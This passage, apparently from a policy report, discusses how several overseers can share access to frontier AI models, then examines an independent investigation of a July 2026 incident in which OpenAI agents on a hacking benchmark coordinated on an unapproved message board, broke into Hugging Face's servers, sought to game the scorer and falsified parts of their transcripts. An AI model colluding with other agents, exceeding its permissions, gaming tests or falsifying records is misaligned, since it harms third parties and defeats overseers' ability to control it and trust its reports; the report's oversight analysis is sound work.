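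CSBS had an interest in choosing an example that embarrassed federal supervisors. But the exchange shows why a second body needs access to both a rating and the evidence behind it. Bair could challenge the rating of 3 only because she knew how short of cash Citigroup was.

### One audit for five medical regulators

Medical device regulators have tried to avoid repeating one another's inspections. Since 2017, after a three-year pilot, the Medical Device Single Audit Program has let manufacturers use one audit for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

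1. The regulators assess private auditing organisations and decide which may take part. They observe some of the audits themselves.
2. The manufacturer hires one of these organisations. The auditor checks how the company designs, makes and monitors its products against an international standard, and adds the special requirements of each country where the company sells.
3. The auditor grades each failure from 1 to 5. It has to warn the regulators within five working days if it finds a single grade 5 failure or at least three at grade 4. Fraud or a threat to public health also triggers a warning.
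4. Each regulator reads the report and decides what to do under its own law.
5. The auditor returns every year and repeats the full audit every third year.

Canada has required this audit for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.

In AI, a common scale of severity would let the European Commission and an American state see immediately whether they disagree about the facts or about what to do. A common core with national additions would let an auditor examine testing, security and incident handling once, then answer separate questions about, say, the EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois law. A regulator would need to keep its own power to investigate, as the American regulator does.

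The programme also has weaknesses that AI regulators shouldn't copy. Manufacturers hire their own auditors, an arrangement that encouraged false reports in Gujarat. The audit covers the company's procedures, not whether each device is safe enough to sell. Without a controlled comparison, it is hard to know how many faults one shared audit misses that five separate inspections would have found.

Europe's breast implant scandal shows the danger of relying on one auditor. Under EU rules, a certificate from one private body let a manufacturer sell throughout the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before auditors arrived for scheduled visits. By the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the company's implants. Having more regulators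 read the same certificate would not have exposed the fraud, because the auditor had never seen the evidence, and finding it required an unannounced visit or a test of the silicone.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Having several overseers is safer if a breach at any one of them would expose only a little sensitive material. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists in late 2025 to help decide who should see what. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) turned the results into an Access–Risk Matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

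The matrix lists kinds of access down the side and security risks across the top, including theft of the model, tampering with it, and access that continues after a project ends. A rating of "high" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps the attacker in an important way but is not the main route, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table below lists some of the dangers and protections that Hurel and colleagues describe.

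| Kind of access | What could go wrong | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Someone trains a copycat model on the answers or finds ways round the safeguards | Limited queries and a review of unusual patterns |
| Reading the model's internals | Someone steals the weights | A sealed computing environment that doesn't allow exports |
| Changing the model | Someone inserts a hidden behaviour or removes safeguards | Experiments on an isolated copy |
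| Test results | Attackers get a list of known weaknesses | Secure storage and agreed rules for disclosure |
| Computing infrastructure | Attackers steal credentials and keep using them | Hardware security keys and automatic expiry |

Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. Asking questions and reading test results carry the least, but even they carry some, because an attacker can use limited access to reach something more valuable. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse. Hurel and colleagues therefore want accounts to expire automatically and developers to check evaluators' security before letting them in.

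They also give an example of sharing that went wrong. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Meta couldn't control the copies after sending them, and someone soon published the full model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network.

Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the RUSI project. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The matrix leaves out access by government regulators, who may be more attractive targets for foreign spies but have better facilities for handling secrets.

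A designer could fill in one copy of the matrix for each overseer and then compare the copies. If three bodies want permission to change the model but only one has a test that requires it, the other two can do without it. The designer also needs to consider what an attacker could do by combining material from different bodies. For example, one body's notes on how the company trains its models and another's list of weaknesses may be more dangerous together than separately.

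### Secrecy inside each overseer

Overseers have their own ways of limiting leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. METR teaches staff not to say even that it lacks access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access. Staff also practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

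The UK's AI Security Institute described similar measures in its early account of testing. It kept a list of named people for each level of access and used separate codenames for the main developers and for each pre-release test.

These rules make sharing harder, because a researcher who isn't allowed to tell a colleague which company she is studying can't tell another organisation either. Agreements between overseers therefore need to name the people on each side who may talk to each other and the kinds of findings they may exchange.

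### Examining a model without taking a copy

Overseers wouldn't need separate copies of a model if they could all examine it where it is stored. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer that evaluators visit the company's premises, because the company can then control access to the weights and training data. But governments may see foreign evaluators on their territory as potential spies, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to negotiate inspections. Remote access is the main alternative.

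Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote access by the attacker's resources and by how deliberate the act has to be. The lowest threat is an evaluator who accidentally posts a password online, and the highest is a foreign state that breaks into the evaluator's systems to steal the weights. An expiring password may be enough protection against the accidental leak, but it won't stop a foreign state.

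- **Restricted interfaces** let an evaluator run only approved kinds of request. They suit narrow tests but may prevent the evaluator from following an unexpected lead.
- **Trusted execution environments** are sealed areas of a computer's hardware. Even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside. Tlaie and Farrell thought these were the most promising way to protect a model during a remote evaluation, but in early 2025 they didn't know whether the method could handle models with billions of parameters.
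- **Secure multi-party computation** lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Developers could use it to find out how common a type of incident is across the industry without revealing their own numbers.
- **Homomorphic encryption** allows calculations on data that stay encrypted throughout. In principle this is ideal for secret models, but it was far from practical for modern language models.
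- **Zero-knowledge proofs** let a company prove a statement, such as that a model passed a test, without revealing the model. It was unclear whether they could work on the largest models.

Several overseers could test the same model through a trusted execution environment. The company loads the model, and the environment calculates its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Each overseer checks that the hash matches that of the version on sale, then submits encrypted tests. The environment returns only the results the parties agreed on beforehand. Each overseer's tests stay secret from the company and the other overseers, and the model's weights never leave the environment.

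A sealed environment would also help governments that want to keep their tests private. The AI Security Institute has said that evaluators need to protect their tests, for example through a promise from the company not to log them. A sealed environment would make evaluators less dependent on that promise.

Remote access protects a company's secrets better than it prevents the company from withholding information. The hash confirms which model the overseers tested, but they would still need records, interviews and inspections to find out whether the company has a more dangerous one elsewhere.

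### Sharing across borders

Sharing is harder when the overseers belong to different governments. Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased American model can break into a common type of industrial control system. The US government and the European Commission would both want to know, but the institute may not be free to tell them everything.

The British institute's agreements with developers and its general duty to keep confidences largely determine what it may share. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A company can solve much of this problem by agreeing in advance that named agencies may exchange its information.

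Article 78 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if a confidentiality agreement adequately protects it. The British and American institutes aren't regulators, so it's unclear whether they would qualify. The Commission could more easily send them a warning that leaves out trade secrets than a full report.

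Classified findings are also hard to share. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence for decades, but the European Commission isn't part of that arrangement. The NSA could therefore probably tell the British government about a dangerous model more easily than it could tell the Commission, even though only the Commission can fine the developer.

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024. Later that year, their AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers had agreed to give both institutes access, so neither institute had to pass confidential information to the other without a developer's consent. Each could run its own tests and compare results with the other. This kind of parallel access has some of the benefits of a joint team.

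The international network of AI institutes began more modestly. It had ten members when it first met in November 2024, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so members didn't have to handle a company's secrets to compare their methods and find out why the same test gave different results in different countries. Such exercises are useful preparation, but they don't give a member access to another country's unreleased models. Hurel and colleagues observe that, beyond the network, governments and evaluators don't always share the methods they discuss.

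A practical agreement could start with information that is urgent but reveals little about how a model works. An institute could tell its counterparts what type of danger it found, how severe it is on a common scale, and whether the company has fixed it, without sending the full evidence. A government that needed more could then ask the company for access, and would know what to ask about.

### Choosing the number of overseers

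Duplication takes extra time and effort, but it is often avoidable. If three evaluators each need 20 working days and go one after another, they take 12 weeks, or about three-quarters of the usual gap between major releases. If they work at the same time, they need only four weeks, though the company's engineers will be busier. The evaluators can reduce the engineers' workload by sending one shared request for documents, to which each can add its own questions.

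The right number of bodies also depends on the kind of access. Several bodies can safely test a model through a restricted interface, and their different methods make it more likely that one finds a problem. Permission to change the model's internals is much riskier, so one specialist body should normally hold it, with a second available to rerun a disputed test. For a developer's internal records, two bodies are a reasonable minimum, and the developer should choose no more than one of them. Keeping the group small would limit leaks, and including a second body would avoid leaving the decision to one alone.

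The overseers should also compare what the company has shown each of them, since this is one of the few ways sharing can reduce withholding. Each could list the models, incidents and training runs it knows about, and a trusted person could check the lists for differences, so the overseers wouldn't need to exchange the documents themselves. California says it found such a difference when it compared what OpenAI had told state investigators with what the company had reported in public. Contracts that separate evaluators to protect trade secrets should make an exception for these lists.

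If the lists differ, the company should have a few days to explain why, since there may be an innocent reason, such as a model with two internal names. If the explanation doesn't satisfy every overseer, any one of them should be able to ask a body with compulsory power to inspect the original records.

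## Testing an arrangement: the Hugging Face investigation

A designer can use seven questions to quickly test any access arrangement before signing it, and a reader can use the same questions to decide whether to trust the report.

1. Does the access fit the question? Investigators should be able to see evidence that could prove the developer's account wrong.
2. Can the developer withdraw the access? If it can, the investigators have a reason to go easy on it, even if it never threatens them.
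3. Who chose and paid the investigators? Free computing and the hope of another invitation count as payment.
4. Who set the scope? A choice of dates can exclude as much as a choice of topics.
5. Who controls publication? It matters what the developer can remove, and whether readers can tell that it has.
6. Who must act on the findings? The answer should be a named person with a deadline.
7. Can a second body check the findings? It needs the same evidence, so someone has to preserve it.

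A poor answer is a good guide to where the gaps will be, though it doesn't make the findings false. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a useful test case for the questions because the investigators wrote at length about their own limits.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

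Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

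Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

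The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed.

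The investigation was planned as two days on OpenAI's premises but grew to three two-day visits because the first set of evidence was too limited. OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

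When the investigators ran the check again on about 1,300 transcripts, they found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. One miss in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Some transcripts had pieces missing, so Wijk and colleagues estimate they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The extra visits changed the findings as well as the level of confidence. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

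Three people couldn't have read all this material. One person reading full-time would need about 27 years even if each transcript contained only a million tokens, and many contained several million. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the two models behind the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a disguised attempt to tamper with Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

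Some of these errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expect that others remain. They couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, although they didn't notice it lying. They think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that no one could have done the work by hand in six days.

The investigators had no chance to question the model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research. It told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

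### What the investigators established

The best-supported finding is that the agents worked together on a large scale. The investigators based this on the agents' messages, which they could match to the agents that wrote them. Agents divided up the work, assigned tasks to one another and sometimes gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. The investigators concluded that the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached.

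Wijk and colleagues also changed the explanation of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI had described the models as intent on obtaining solutions to the test, but the investigators found that most agents seemed to want information about the scoring software. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 had this as their main motive and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' transcripts. This matters for test design because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have removed the more common motive. However, an AI agent classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They also thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

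The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part or limited what they did. Most carried on, including one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

On concealment, the investigators found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they saw were small, obvious trials. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely discussed hiding from people. This is weaker evidence than the message board, because more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

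### What they could not establish

METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Under the proposal, the researchers should find out what the agents did, whether the agents would do worse in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would work.

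METR asked for the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. This work could take weeks or months, so METR accepted that a narrower inquiry might come first to give the public basic facts.

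The Hugging Face inquiry was the narrower kind. Six of its seven questions closely followed METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was about the benchmark. The table lists the main gaps.

| What remained unknown | Which limit caused the gap | Access that would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the main model would do this again, or do something worse | No use of the model; question outside the scope | Supervised tests of the model on an isolated computer |
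| How training produced the behaviour | Scope; OpenAI also redacted some details of training | Searches of training data and records, then retraining without parts of the data |
| Whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern | Scope and dates | Records of similar incidents since May |
| Everything the agents broke into | Scope | Security logs from OpenAI and the other companies affected |
| Whether agents altered the evidence later | Dates; no direct access to OpenAI's systems | Transcripts and server logs up to 20 July |
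| Why staff didn't act on earlier warnings | Scope | Alerts, internal messages and interviews with the people who responded |
| Whether the remedies would work | Scope | Permission to attack the new controls |
| How many errors the AI analysis contains | Time | Several more weeks, more people and a second model to repeat the reading |

The gap about warnings is perhaps the most serious for oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI's own documents give the details. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an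 outage and a second alert in early July, OpenAI tightened some controls and resumed the tests on 7 July. It says the leaders handling that response didn't know about the message board or its significance.

So someone at OpenAI had already found the crucial fact, but it hadn't reached the people in charge when the tests restarted. An outside investigator would want to know who read the June alert, what they wrote about it and why it went no further. The alert fell within the agreed dates, so a longer period alone wouldn't have helped. The seven questions covered the agents' conduct but not the company's. METR's proposal also concentrates on the models, so even if OpenAI had accepted all of it, the investigators would have needed an extra question about how staff responded.

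OpenAI said the period began on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services that day, and ended on 13 July because that was the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The end date fits Hugging Face's account. But the agents went on to break into OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July. By then the agents could have altered earlier messages. The investigators thought this unlikely, partly because every deletion attempt they found had failed, but they had no transcripts from the final week to check.

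Locking away the main model was a sensible precaution just after it had helped to attack another company, but that doesn't explain why supervised tests remained impossible throughout August. OpenAI didn't give a more detailed reason. Such tests could have shown how often the model attacks outside systems when a task is impossible, and whether a clear instruction stops it. OpenAI says the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The investigators couldn't check this because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

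### The seven answers

The access suited questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. It was poorly suited to questions about causes, so the parties mostly left those out.

The investigators needed a new invitation for each visit, so OpenAI could have ended their access after the first. No American law required it to report the incident, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting duties apply to models on the market. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to make so much detail public. In practice, the company became more generous as the work went on. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

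A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for this, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter argued that if companies won't offer such access, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity. A legal requirement would have removed the investigators' worry about future invitations, because OpenAI couldn't have refused the next inquiry.

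OpenAI agreed to work with METR and Redwood, and no public body had a say in the choice. METR took no fee, as usual, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits during the six days. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance. Nobody profited from the credits, but the investigators couldn't have processed the transcripts in the time they had without them.

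Both sides agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the dates. OpenAI's extra question about the benchmark was fair, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The answer also shifts some attention from OpenAI to the benchmark. A better agreement would have let the investigators add their own question after seeing the evidence.

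OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report contained more than 100. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Their report opens with an assurance, also given in METR's Frontier Risk Report, that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

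A smaller problem was that the investigators did much of the writing away from OpenAI's offices, without being able to recheck the transcripts. In a few places they say they couldn't confirm how an episode ended. Read-only access until publication would have been an easy solution.

The terms that Wijk and colleagues describe did not require anyone to act on their findings or respond to their report. OpenAI did promise to review the incident with its Safety and Security Committee, and it has announced stricter rules. Under one of them, staff are expected to pause an activity after the most severe kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In October, METR published a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring, which covers part of what the August inquiry left out.

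Other organizations could check only some of the work. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records and counted about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder, but it couldn't see the reasoning behind them. CrowdStrike, a security company advising OpenAI, helped validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it and their own came out on 26 August, so they couldn't confirm its claims.

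ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) had called for a thorough investigation with support from independent auditors. If OpenAI or a court gave such auditors the unredacted report and the transcripts, they could still trace a new sample of messages. They could also reread some of the transcripts with an open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers, so that no rival developer saw the transcripts. They might be able to test the main model too, because OpenAI said in August that it had quarantined the weights, which suggests that it kept them.
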